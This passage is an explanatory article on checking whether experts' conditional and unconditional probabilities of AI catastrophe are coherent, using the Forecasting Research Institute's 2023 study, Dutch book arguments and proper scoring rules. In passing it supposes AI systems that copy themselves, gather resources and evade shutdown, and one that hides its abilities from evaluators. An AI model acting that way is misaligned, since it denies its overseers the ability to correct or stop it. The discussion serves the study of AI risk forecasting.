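# Coherence between warning-shot-conditional and unconditional AI catastrophe probabilities

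## The four probabilities experts are asked for

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often give a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some surveys also ask about a nearer, smaller event that forecasters call a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of the catastrophe, that happens by a stated year. The expert estimates the probability of the warning shot, the probability of the catastrophe if the warning shot occurs, and the probability of the catastrophe if it does not. With the overall estimate, that makes four numbers. Under probability theory, only some combinations of these numbers are consistent, so anyone who has all four can check them without knowing much about AI or waiting to see who was right.

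### Probability as a degree of belief

Experts cannot estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because it would be the first of its kind. They give subjective probabilities instead, which measure how strongly a person believes, given what they know now, that something will happen. Two well-informed people can hold very different subjective probabilities for the same event without either having reasoned badly, but each person's own probabilities must be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% cannot also put the chance of rain with strong wind at 40%, because every day with both is a day with rain.

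It helps to picture an expert's uncertainty as 1,000 possible futures, with more places going to the kinds of future that the expert finds more plausible. Take an invented expert who gives these four answers:

| Symbol | What the expert estimates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | A catastrophe, whether or not a warning shot occurs | 10% |
| P(W) | A warning shot by the deadline | 30% |
| P(C\|W) | A catastrophe, supposing that a warning shot occurs | 25% |
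| P(C\|¬W) | A catastrophe, supposing that no warning shot occurs | 8% |

P(C) is the unconditional estimate, the one that usually appears in headlines. The bar means "given" and ¬ means "not", so P(C|W) is the probability of catastrophe given a warning shot. It is the proportion of the 300 futures with a warning shot that go on to catastrophe, which the expert thinks is a quarter, or 75 of them. P(C|¬W) is the same proportion for the 700 futures in which the deadline passes without one.

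P(C|W) is easy to confuse with other probabilities. The chance that a warning shot *and* a catastrophe both happen is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. This is much lower than the conditional probability of 25% because it is a share of all futures, including those with no warning shot. P(W|C) is the share of catastrophic futures that had a warning shot first. It can be very different from P(C|W), just as nearly everyone who wins a lottery bought a ticket but hardly anyone who buys a ticket wins. An expert can also give a high P(C|W) while thinking that a warning shot is very unlikely.

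### Why ask for more than the headline number

The most detailed use of such questions in AI forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which in April and May 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk, 11 of them "concerned" and 11 "skeptics". Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. An FRI tournament the year before had found the same split between AI specialists and superforecasters, and neither side had persuaded the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up as a search for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would shift a person's estimate of catastrophe by 2100.

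An unconditional estimate doesn't show which questions would change an expert's mind. Two experts can both say 10%, even though one would triple that estimate after a serious AI accident and the other, who already expects such accidents, would not change it. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it does not, her estimate falls to 15.7%.

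Alice's case also shows why P(W) belongs on the list. P(C|W) measures how far an expert's estimate would move after a warning shot, but the expert may be almost certain that no warning shot will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would greatly raise someone's estimate, however improbable the event is. They distinguish red flags from cruxes, which they rank by how much a person *expects* to learn. P(W) is also useful because surveyors can score forecasts about 2030 decades before they can score forecasts about 2100.

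The other reason to ask is to check whether the headline estimate fits the expert's other beliefs about the future. People often choose a headline figure by feel and may never have worked out what it implies. One skeptic in FRI's study had given 0.2% for existential catastrophe, then answered a set of questions that split the risk into steps, which implied about a hundredth of that figure. The skeptic admitted to having "been hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting zero, and cut the headline figure to 0.1%. The two sets of questions differed in wording, so this was not a clean test, but it shows how much a person's overall estimate can differ from what their estimates of the parts imply before anyone compares them. Warning-shot questions split the future into only two parts, which makes the comparison simpler.

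### What counts as a warning shot, and as a catastrophe

"Something goes badly wrong with AI" is too vague to use as a condition. Two experts could imagine different incidents, and one expert could imagine a minor incident when estimating P(W) and a horrific one when estimating P(C|W). FRI therefore used thresholds in its "Warning shot" question, asking whether, by 2030, an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do over $10 billion of damage (in 2023 dollars) within three days.

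A second question, "Escalating warning shots", required two events by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days, a tenth of the damage threshold in the single-event question. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Small differences in wording aside, any future with both events also includes one large enough to be a "Warning shot", so an expert should not consider the pair more likely than the single event. The two conditions still describe different worlds, because people may learn and recover after one disaster, whereas a larger one within three years suggests that they did not.

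FRI asked the escalating question in two versions, one meant to take about ten minutes and the other about an hour, and added clarifications while the longer one was open. Drone strikes in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI. Harm from AI acting on its own would count, and so would a terrorist's bioweapon if advanced AI had made it much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could otherwise have obtained. A fall in a company's share price would not count as "damage". A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, would make the final ruling. For an event to count, more than 80% of them had to believe that it would not have reached the thresholds without AI developments after 2022.

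The single-event question had only the quick version and came without these clarifications, so its forecasters had to decide such cases themselves. Under a literal reading, a catastrophe could also count as its own warning shot. For example, an AI system that killed everyone within three days in 2029 would have caused more than 10,000 deaths. This hardly matters to an expert who thinks extinction before 2030 is out of the question, but for other experts it raises P(C|W) by including futures in which nobody had any warning. "By 2030" could also mean the start or the end of 2030, whereas some of FRI's other questions specify the exact date.

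FRI asked whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years. FRI used the same 80% rule to determine whether AI was the cause. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count.

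FRI's definition of existential catastrophe sets a very high bar, so its probability is a poor guide to the probability of lesser disasters. A skeptic whom the report calls Blake gave 0.1% for existential catastrophe but 1.5% for AI killing at least 60% of humanity within five years. One of the concerned participants put a tentative 10% on an AI takeover that does not lead to extinction, which might not count as a catastrophe under FRI's definition. Both conditional estimates have to use the same definition as the unconditional one, or comparing the four numbers is pointless.

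### Why a warning shot can push the estimate either way

The invented expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% if a warning shot occurs and 8% if none does. The reasoning behind such answers is that a disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous. Many of FRI's skeptics argued that AI was unlikely to do people much harm by 2030, and that society would respond well if early signs of harm appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that escalating warning shots would be evidence against both beliefs. A decade without a warning shot would be mild evidence the other way, because more capable systems would have come into use without the harm some people had feared.

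But a disaster can also frighten people into acting. Governments might restrict the most dangerous systems, or developers might slow down and spend more on safety, making a later catastrophe less likely than if the disaster had not happened. An FRI moderator had proposed a case in which a person gives an AI system a harmless task, such as making a dinner reservation, and the system tries to copy itself widely, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Blake thought that a limited incident of this sort "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". Proof of real physical harm, though, would raise Blake's risk estimate slightly, because it would suggest that the hoped-for safeguards were not working, and continued or growing harm would raise it further.

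The strength of the protective effect depends on much more than the number of deaths. People have to trace the harm to AI, which could be hard after a pandemic of uncertain origin, and respond by making AI safer rather than, say, buying more of it for defense.

An event can lower an estimate even if nobody responds to it. A related FRI question was whether evaluators would find that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A concerned participant with the alias Ume would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if the answer were "yes". Ume argued that a hostile system clever enough to pass the test would have good reason to hide its abilities, and that testers would be reckless to let it try. A system that openly demonstrated these abilities would therefore probably be aligned, meaning that its goals match what its makers intended. Other participants drew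 the opposite conclusion from a "yes".

Ume considered the futures that contain the event, along with everything else that tends to come with it, as a conditional probability requires. An expert might instead hold the rest of the world fixed and ask what the event by itself would *cause*. The two readings can change an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the United States passes strict AI laws. The laws may reduce the risk, yet an expert who learns that they passed may become more worried, because legislators probably had an alarming reason to pass them. Judging by what participants wrote, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most used the first reading, the one P(C|W) calls for. So a high P(C|W) is not evidence that the expert thinks warning shots themselves cause harm.

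Experts disagree about the direction. Of the seven concerned participants who answered the longer version of the escalating question, three would have raised their estimate after a "yes" and four would have lowered it. Checking the four numbers for coherence can't settle who is right. For example, two experts could both say 10% for catastrophe and 30% for a warning shot. One thinks the bad news in a warning shot would outweigh the benefit of the response to it, and answers 17% with a warning shot and 7% without. The other thinks the response would matter more, and answers 3% with and 13% without. Both sets of answers are coherent, which means that all four numbers in each set could belong to a single probability distribution.

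### Asking for three numbers or four

A surveyor can ask for all four probabilities, or ask for three and calculate the fourth, since the law of total probability, P(C) = P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)P(C|¬W), normally determines the fourth from the other three. For each event, FRI asked for the probability of catastrophe, the probability of the event, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe without the event from these answers, so the study's figures for a world without a warning shot did not come directly from participants. (FRI writes U for the catastrophe and C for the event, so its P(U|C) is P(C|W) here.)

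With 37 candidate events, most of them allotted ten minutes each, there was an obvious case for leaving a question out. But any mistake in the other three answers then carries over into the calculated number. If an expert overstates P(C|W), the calculated P(C|¬W) comes out too low, and unless it is impossibly low, nobody has a reason to notice. The invented expert would have had no reason to mention 8%. The surveyor would have filled in whatever figure the other answers required, and the expert might not have recognized it.

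The four-number format asks the expert for that judgment directly, so the surveyor can compare the stated figure with the calculated one. This works only if the expert actually makes the fourth judgment. An expert who knows the formula can calculate the fourth number from the other three, in which case the answers will agree perfectly and the surveyor will learn nothing new about what the expert believes.

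## How the total probability check works

The law of total probability comes from sorting the expert's possible futures into two groups, those with a warning shot by the deadline and those without, and counting the catastrophes in each. The invented expert's answers imply 75 catastrophes in the 300 futures with a warning shot and 56, or 8%, in the 700 without one. Every future belongs to exactly one group, so the total is 131 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 13.1%, but the expert gave an overall probability of 10%.

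In symbols, the counting goes like this:

P(C) = P(C and W) + P(C and ¬W)

P(C) = P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)P(C|¬W)

The top line adds up catastrophes with a warning shot and catastrophes without one, which cannot both happen. The bottom line rewrites each term as a product, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, include both the adding rule and the multiplying rule among the properties that every coherent set of conditional probabilities has. The equation has five terms on paper, but P(¬W) is just 1 − P(W), so four answers are enough. For the invented expert:

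0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 8% = 7.5% + 5.6% = 13.1%

The residual is the implied P(C) minus the stated P(C), here 13.1% − 10% = 3.1 percentage points. It is positive when the stated P(C) is lower than the other three answers imply, and negative when it is higher.

The sum works only if the two conditions are exact opposites. Suppose a survey asks about a warning shot by 2030, and an expert reads "no warning shot" as "no warning shot ever". Futures in which the first warning shot comes in 2035 belong to neither group, so the sum omits any catastrophes in them. The four answers also have to reflect the same state of knowledge. If an expert gives the headline figure in January and the conditional estimates in June, a residual may reflect something the expert learned in between rather than a mistake.

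### One residual, several possible repairs

The check shows that the four answers conflict, but it can't show which of them is wrong. The invented expert could restore coherence by changing any one answer and keeping the other three:

| Answer changed | From | To | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 10% | 13.1% | 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 8% |
| P(C\|W) | 25% | 14.7% | (10% − 5.6%) ÷ 0.3 |
| P(C\|¬W) | 8% | 3.6% | (10% − 7.5%) ÷ 0.7 |
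| P(W) | 30% | 11.8% | (10% − 8%) ÷ (25% − 8%) |

Each repair corresponds to a different mistake. The expert may have given a headline figure out of habit, and it may be too low given their other beliefs. Or they may have considered the headline figure carefully but overestimated the danger after a warning shot, the danger without one, or the probability of a warning shot. Several answers could each be slightly off, and some of the gap may be random error. An expert who learns of the conflict can also adjust several numbers at once, but then has to decide how much to change each one.

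The size of the change each estimate would need has nothing to do with how likely that estimate is to be wrong. The headline figure needs the smallest change, 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 for P(C|¬W), 10.3 for P(C|W) and 18.2 for P(W), but these differences come from the arithmetic. P(C|W) affects only 30% of the futures, so it has to fall by 3.1 ÷ 0.3 points to lower the total by 3.1. Changing P(W) moves futures from one group to the other, and because the two groups' catastrophe rates differ by only 17 points, many futures have to move. If the two conditional estimates were equal, changing P(W) would not change the total.

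Some conflicts can be resolved in fewer ways. Suppose the invented expert had put P(C), the total probability of catastrophe, at 5% and kept the other answers. That would mean 50 catastrophes in 1,000 futures. The futures without a warning shot already contain 56, so no value of P(C|W) would resolve the conflict. The futures with a warning shot contain 75, so no value of P(C|¬W) would either. Changing P(W) also fails, because 5% is below both conditional estimates and a weighted average of the two can't be lower than both. The only single change that works is raising P(C) to 13.1%. P(C) still need not be the only mistake, since the expert could have been wrong about two of the other answers.

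### Limits that apply with fewer answers

P(C) is a weighted average of P(C|W) and P(C|¬W), so it must lie between them, whatever the value of P(W). An expert who says 5% overall, 25% with a warning shot and 8% without one is therefore incoherent. The invented expert's 10% lies between 8% and 25%, so finding the conflict in that expert's estimates requires the full equation.

P(C|W) also has an upper limit that does not depend on P(C|¬W). The probability of both a warning shot and a catastrophe, P(W)P(C|W), cannot exceed P(C), so P(C|W) cannot exceed P(C)/P(W). For the invented expert, the limit is 10% ÷ 30%, or about 33%, and the stated 25% is below it.

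In a three-question survey, the law of total probability gives the missing estimate as:

P(C|¬W) = (P(C) − P(W)P(C|W)) ÷ (1 − P(W))

The result has to be between 0 and 1. It is negative exactly when P(C|W) exceeds P(C)/P(W), so the lower limit adds nothing new. The upper limit matters only when P(C) is higher than the chance of no warning shot, either because catastrophe seems likely or because a warning shot seems almost certain. The upper limit also applies to conditions other than warning shots. In FRI's study, a finding that AI models could replicate and evade shutdown would have lowered Ume's probability of catastrophe from 60% to 3%. Nearly all of the 60% must then come from futures without that finding, where the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 100%. Ume's two figures are therefore coherent only if Ume thought the finding no more than about 41% likely.

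*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) separates conditions that are equations from conditions that are only bounds. For example, the chance that tomorrow is warm and rainy plus the chance that it is cold and rainy must equal the chance that it is rainy. A forecaster who gives all three numbers violates this equation if the sum is off by even one percentage point. If the forecaster instead gives the chances of "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the numbers are constrained only by bounds, like the earlier one on rain with strong wind.

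Answers to a four-question warning-shot survey can be checked against an equation, while answers to a three-question survey can be checked only against bounds, which are much easier to satisfy. Suppose nobody had asked the invented expert for P(C|¬W). The 300 futures with a warning shot contain 75 catastrophes, and the other 700 could contain any number from 0 to 700, so any P(C) from 7.5% to 77.5% would pass. Someone who picked all three answers uniformly at random between 0% and 100% would pass half the time, but someone who picked four answers this way would almost never satisfy the equation. A low rate of incoherence in a three-question survey is therefore weak evidence that people answered carefully.

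How strict the bounds are depends mostly on how P(C) compares with P(W):

| P(C) | P(W) | Highest coherent P(C\|W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% or less | 100% |

The limit is tight when catastrophe is much less likely than a warning shot. A skeptic might say 0.1% for catastrophe, 30% for a warning shot and 1% for catastrophe given a warning shot. These answers are inconsistent, even though all three might seem reasonable for someone who isn't very worried. The last two imply a 0.3% chance (30% × 1%) of a warning shot followed by catastrophe, which is three times the skeptic's estimate for catastrophe with or without a warning shot.

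The limit is loose when a warning shot is unlikely, and it disappears once P(W) is no higher than P(C). Asking the fourth question also helps less then. If an expert gives 10% for catastrophe and 1% for a warning shot, raising P(C|W) from 0% to 100% lowers the implied P(C|¬W) only from 10.1% to 9.1%. An expert who rounds to the nearest 1% could therefore give almost any P(C|W) without creating a noticeable residual. If P(W) is exactly zero, the equation multiplies P(C|W) by zero, so the check can't test it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, point out that under their definition, coherence places no restrictions on estimates conditional on an event with probability zero.

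### A set of bets that loses in every case

The Dutch book argument is the best-known explanation of why it matters that an expert's four rough guesses don't quite fit together. It imagines the expert betting on those guesses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". The statistician Bruno de Finetti later used a version of it as a foundation for probability theory.

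The argument treats a probability as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The invented expert thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely, so the expert should be willing to buy or sell a bet on catastrophe for 10 cents. Gilio and Sanfilippo explain that de Finetti handled conditional probabilities with bets that are called off if their condition fails. A bet on C given W costs the expert 25 cents. It pays $1 if there is a warning shot and then a catastrophe, and nothing if there is a warning shot but no catastrophe. If there is no warning shot, the expert gets the 25 cents back.

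A bettor who knows nothing about AI can now offer the expert four trades at the expert's own prices. The expert sells a bet on C, buys a bet on C given W, buys a bet on C given ¬W, and buys 0.17 of a bet on W, which costs 5.1 cents and pays 17 cents if there is a warning shot. The table gives the expert's gain or loss in cents:

| Trade | W and C | W, no C | C, no W | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
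| Sells C at 10 cents | −90 | +10 | −90 | +10 |
| Buys C given W at 25 cents | +75 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys C given ¬W at 8 cents | 0 | 0 | +92 | −8 |
| Buys 0.17 of W at 30 cents | +11.9 | +11.9 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| **Total** | **−3.1** | **−3.1** | **−3.1** | **−3.1** |

The 0.17 evens out the expert's results. With only the three bets on catastrophe, the expert would lose 15 cents if there were a warning shot and gain 2 cents if there were not, regardless of whether a catastrophe followed. These results differ by 17 cents, the same as the 17-point gap between the two conditional estimates, and a 17-cent bet on W makes them equal.

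The guaranteed loss of 3.1 cents per dollar equals the residual of 3.1 points. The three bets that the expert buys cost 38.1 cents in total. Together they pay 25 cents if there is no catastrophe and $1 more if there is. In effect, the expert has paid 13.1 cents for a bet on catastrophe after selling the same bet for 10 cents. If the residual were negative, the bettor would reverse all four trades. If it were zero, the expert would be safe. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a loss.

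### Nobody has to accept the bets

One objection is that the expert can refuse to bet. Even a willing expert may never meet anyone who notices the opportunity, or may meet someone who offers the trades in reverse, in which case the expert gains 3.1 cents whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mere possibility of a sure loss therefore does not make incoherent beliefs irrational.

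People also have reasons to turn down bets at fair odds. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. The seller of a bet gets money now and may have to pay later, which can make selling at a given price more attractive than buying at it. Bets on AI catastrophe are an extreme case. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the seller keeps the 10 cents and nobody is left to collect the dollar. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how likely a sensible person thinks extinction is from the price at which they would sell such a bet.

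The usual reply is that the bets only expose an existing fault. The invented expert values a dollar in the event of catastrophe at 10 cents when it is described simply and at 13.1 cents when it is described in parts. Ramsey considered it absurd for a person's choices to depend on how the options are described. This is a problem even if nobody places a bet, and even though the expert could have won. A funder who uses the expert's answers to decide whether a safety project is worth its cost could fund it based on the three component estimates but reject it based on the headline figure.

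This reply assumes that people's degrees of belief should guide how they value options, and that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, given idealizing assumptions like these, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options. It leaves open whether every incoherent person is irrational, since someone could fail to be certain of a mathematical theorem because they don't know the proof. That excuse is less convincing for the four warning-shot numbers, which anyone can check with two multiplications and an addition, but it partly excuses an expert who answered quickly and never did the arithmetic. The Dutch book argument gives such an expert a good reason to revise the answers, but it doesn't show that the expert reasons badly in general.

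### A coherent set that always scores better

A related argument uses accuracy instead of money. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning people expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes that an event is 60% likely. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 65% gives a slightly worse 0.2425. If the score were the plain difference instead of its square, reporting 65% would improve the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

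Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty however events turn out. No coherent set can be beaten in this way. Their proof covers any continuous proper scoring rule, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a weaker assumption than continuity is enough. The original theorem applies only to unconditional forecasts, but Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, extend it to conditional ones. A conditional forecast, like a conditional bet, counts only if its condition occurs.

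One coherent set of answers that always does better than the invented expert's under the Brier score is 11.53% for P(C), 29.74% for P(W), 23.47% for P(C|W) and 6.47% for P(C|¬W). Its penalty is about 0.0005 lower in each of the four cases in the betting table. That is a very small improvement, since the expert's total penalty would be between 0.11 and 1.86 depending on the case. Being incoherent by 3.1 points reduces the expert's accuracy much less than being wrong about whether a catastrophe will happen.

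The theorem still allows some coherent sets of probabilities to score worse than an incoherent one. For example, if the expert raised only P(C), to 13.1%, the answers would be coherent, but they would score worse than the original ones if no catastrophe happened. A coherent expert with poor judgment can also easily score worse than an incoherent one with good judgment.

The accuracy argument avoids the objection that nobody has to bet, but it requires the expert to care about accuracy as measured by a proper scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues recount de Finetti's proof that the betting test and the Brier-score test lead a person to the same forecasts. An expert who accepts either argument therefore has to satisfy the same equation.

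### Percentage points or log-odds

Percentage points are the simplest scale for comparing residuals across experts, but on that scale a one-point gap counts the same whether the headline figure is tiny or large. Suppose a skeptic states a 0.1% probability of catastrophe but gives other answers that imply 1.1%, while a worried expert states 20% but gives answers that imply 21%. Both have a residual of one point, but the skeptic's implied probability is 11 times the headline figure, while the worried expert's two figures are almost the same.

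Log-odds capture this difference. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and a residual in log-odds is the implied P(C) minus the stated P(C) after converting both:

| Expert | Stated P(C) | Implied P(C) | Residual in points | Implied odds ÷ stated odds | Residual in log-odds |
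|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.0 | 11.1 | 2.41 |
| Invented expert | 10% | 13.1% | 3.1 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Worried expert | 20% | 21% | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

The invented expert is the least coherent of the three when residuals are measured in percentage points, but the skeptic is by far the least coherent in log-odds. If the skeptic and the worried expert both gave component answers that implied double their stated odds, their residuals would be equal in log-odds, but the skeptic's would be about 0.1 percentage points and the worried expert's about 13.

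Hess and Levine find a similar contrast when they measure the conflict between someone's probability that an event will happen and their probability that it won't. Squared error depends only on the absolute size of the gap, while a measure derived from the logarithmic scoring rule gives the same gap more weight when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Their approximation for small gaps gives a squared gap about 160 times as much weight at 0.1% as at 20%.

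The right scale depends on what the surveyor wants to know. Percentage points make more sense for decisions that depend on expected harm. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, one point represents 80 million expected deaths, whether the starting probability is 0.1% or 20%. Points also correspond directly to the sure loss in the betting argument. Log-odds are better for measuring how far apart two beliefs are, because they show how much evidence it would take to move from one to the other. A person would need evidence about 11 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to move from 0.1% to 1.1%, but only 1.06 times as likely to move from 20% to 21%.

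Log-odds have their own problems when probabilities are very low. A stated 0.1% may be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, a threefold range in odds, so harmless rounding can look like serious incoherence. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the surveyor has to drop it or replace it with a small number. Choosing 0.001% instead of 0.01% adds 2.3 to the residual, nearly as much as the skeptic's whole residual in the table. The choice of scale also affects group averages, since large residuals in points tend to come from worried experts and large residuals in log-odds from skeptics. A survey that includes both kinds of expert should therefore report residuals on both scales, along with the stated probabilities, so that readers can see whose answers are producing the result.

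## What surveys on AI risk have found

The main published evidence on whether experts' conditional and unconditional estimates fit together comes from FRI's 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues put 37 possible events to the 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Three of the 37 questions were about warning shots, and the others ranged from a war between major powers to a six-month pause in AI research. For each event, the researchers calculated P(C|¬W) from the participant's other three answers and checked whether the result was possible. (W here stands for whichever event the question described.)

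### How FRI checked the answers

The researchers looked for sets of answers in which P(W)P(C|W) was larger than P(C), which makes the calculated P(C|¬W) negative. They asked the participants who gave those answers to revise them, and dropped a set if the participant declined or the new answers were still impossible. They dropped six of the 647 sets this way.

They dropped seven more sets because the calculated P(C|¬W) was exactly 0% or 100%. Such a value is coherent, but it means that catastrophe would be impossible, or certain, if the event did not happen. The researchers thought nobody was likely to believe that about any of these events, so they treated the answers as mistakes. In total they dropped 13 sets, or 2%. One question accounted for four of them, and no other question lost more than two.

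Rosenberg and colleagues think 2% is about right for "people who know what they're doing and just made a few honest mistakes". But only the six impossible sets, or 0.9%, broke a rule of probability, and that count excludes any set that a participant corrected when asked. The researchers report how many sets failed after revision but not how many they sent back. The second number would be more useful for judging how well people keep such estimates consistent on their own, since few surveys offer a second try.

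Participants also skipped questions, so about a fifth of the 814 possible sets (22 people times 37 questions) are missing. If people tended to skip the events they found hardest to think about, the remaining sets are probably more coherent than the full 814 would have been.

### How often random answers would pass

Rosenberg and colleagues admit that a "dart-throwing chimp" would sometimes give coherent answers. The earlier figure of one half for random answers assumes that someone picks P(C), P(W) and P(C|W) independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

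The calculated P(C|¬W) is negative when P(C) is less than P(W)P(C|W). Since P(C) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given product equals that product. P(W) and P(C|W) are independent and each average 1/2, so their product averages 1/4. A quarter of random sets therefore give a negative P(C|¬W).

The calculated P(C|¬W) is above 100% when P(C) is so high that the futures without the event couldn't contain enough catastrophes, even if every one of them ended in catastrophe. In symbols:

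P(C) > P(W)P(C|W) + P(¬W)

1 − P(C) < P(W)(1 − P(C|W))

The lower line is a rearrangement of the upper one. It has the same form as the condition for a negative value, with 1 − P(C) in place of P(C) and 1 − P(C|W) in place of P(C|W). Those quantities are also uniform between 0 and 1, so another quarter of random sets fail this way. No set can fail both ways, so half pass. Three quarters pass if the surveyor looks only for negative values, which are the only kind of impossible answer that FRI describes looking for.

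About 162 of 647 random sets of answers would have failed FRI's test, so its participants clearly did much better than chance. Their low failure rate would be stronger evidence of careful reasoning if careless but plausible answers usually failed, but on many of FRI's questions such answers would have passed.

### Where the check had little chance of failing

The check is stricter for participants who give a lower P(C). The chance that the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is no larger than t is t(1 − ln t), so a participant who gives a P(C) of 25% and picks the other two answers at random avoids a negative result about 60% of the time. With a P(C) of 0.1%, the same participant would avoid a negative result less than 1% of the time.

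Concerned participants had even more room than this suggests, because they thought most of the events were unlikely. On 24 of the 37 questions, including all three warning-shot questions, their median P(W) was no higher than 25%, which was also their median P(C) at the start of the study. A participant with estimates in that range for P(W) and of 25% for P(C) could have given any P(C|W) from 0% to 100% and still passed.

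Ume, a concerned participant, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 60%, but would have lowered it to 3% if evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown. Ume gave that finding a 6% chance, so the calculated probability of catastrophe without it, P(C|¬W), is 63.6%. If Ume had answered 90% instead of 3%, P(C|¬W) would have been 58.1%. Both figures are believable for someone who starts at 60%, so nobody could have used the check to tell which answer Ume meant.

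Skeptics' low headline figures should have made the coherence check much harder to pass, but many skeptics gave the same probability of catastrophe if the event happened, P(C|W), as they gave overall, P(C). Those answers always pass, because the calculated P(C|¬W) then also equals P(C), whatever the value of P(W). On 17 of the 37 questions, the median skeptic expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from finding out whether the event happened. Some of those skeptics had probably considered the event and decided it was irrelevant, and others may have repeated their headline figure because they had ten minutes and no better estimate, but the check counts both kinds of answer as coherent.

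The question on which Rosenberg and colleagues dropped four sets of forecasts asked whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from FRI's earlier tournament would put the risk from AI at 5% or more. Skeptics did expect to change their minds if this happened. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, gives this event a 5% chance, and would raise their own estimate to 5% if it happened has implied at least a 0.25% chance of catastrophe (5% × 5%), which contradicts the 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say whose forecasts they dropped or exactly what was wrong with them, but a skeptic could easily give inconsistent forecasts this way.

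We can therefore learn something from the 2% about the skeptics who expected to change their minds, but almost nothing about the concerned group's answers on warning shots.

### What the two groups expected from a warning shot

The single-event question asked about more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and the escalating question asked about two disasters within three years of each other. These are the median answers, with P(C|¬W) calculated:

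| Question | Group | P(W) | P(C\|W) | P(C\|¬W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (ten minutes) | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The groups disagreed about both how likely warning shots were and what they would mean. The median concerned participant thought the pair of disasters was 45 times as likely as the median skeptic did in the ten-minute version, and 20 times as likely in the one-hour version. Both groups gave the pair a lower probability than the single event, which is consistent with the rules of probability.

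The skeptics' median was higher with a warning shot than without one on all three questions. In the one-hour version, their median with escalating warning shots was 13 times their median without them, but still only 1.3%. The concerned group's estimate was 10 percentage points higher with a single warning shot than without one. That increase was far larger than the skeptics' entire estimate, but it less than doubled the concerned group's own.

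In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median was about 14 points higher with the two disasters in the escalating warning shots question than without them. In the one-hour version, which asked about the same two disasters, it was about 6 points lower.

The reversal also affects how useful the question appears to be as a crux. For each pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, FRI calculated how much learning the answer should reduce their disagreement, as a share of the largest possible reduction. The median was 1% for the ten-minute version, a slight narrowing of the disagreement, and −0.9% for the one-hour version, a slight widening. The most likely outcome by far is that the two disasters don't happen. In the one-hour version, that outcome would leave the typical concerned participant a little more worried and the typical skeptic about as worried as before.

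It is tempting to conclude that, with more time, people realized how strongly governments would respond to such disasters. The medians alone can't show this, because several other things could have produced the same change:

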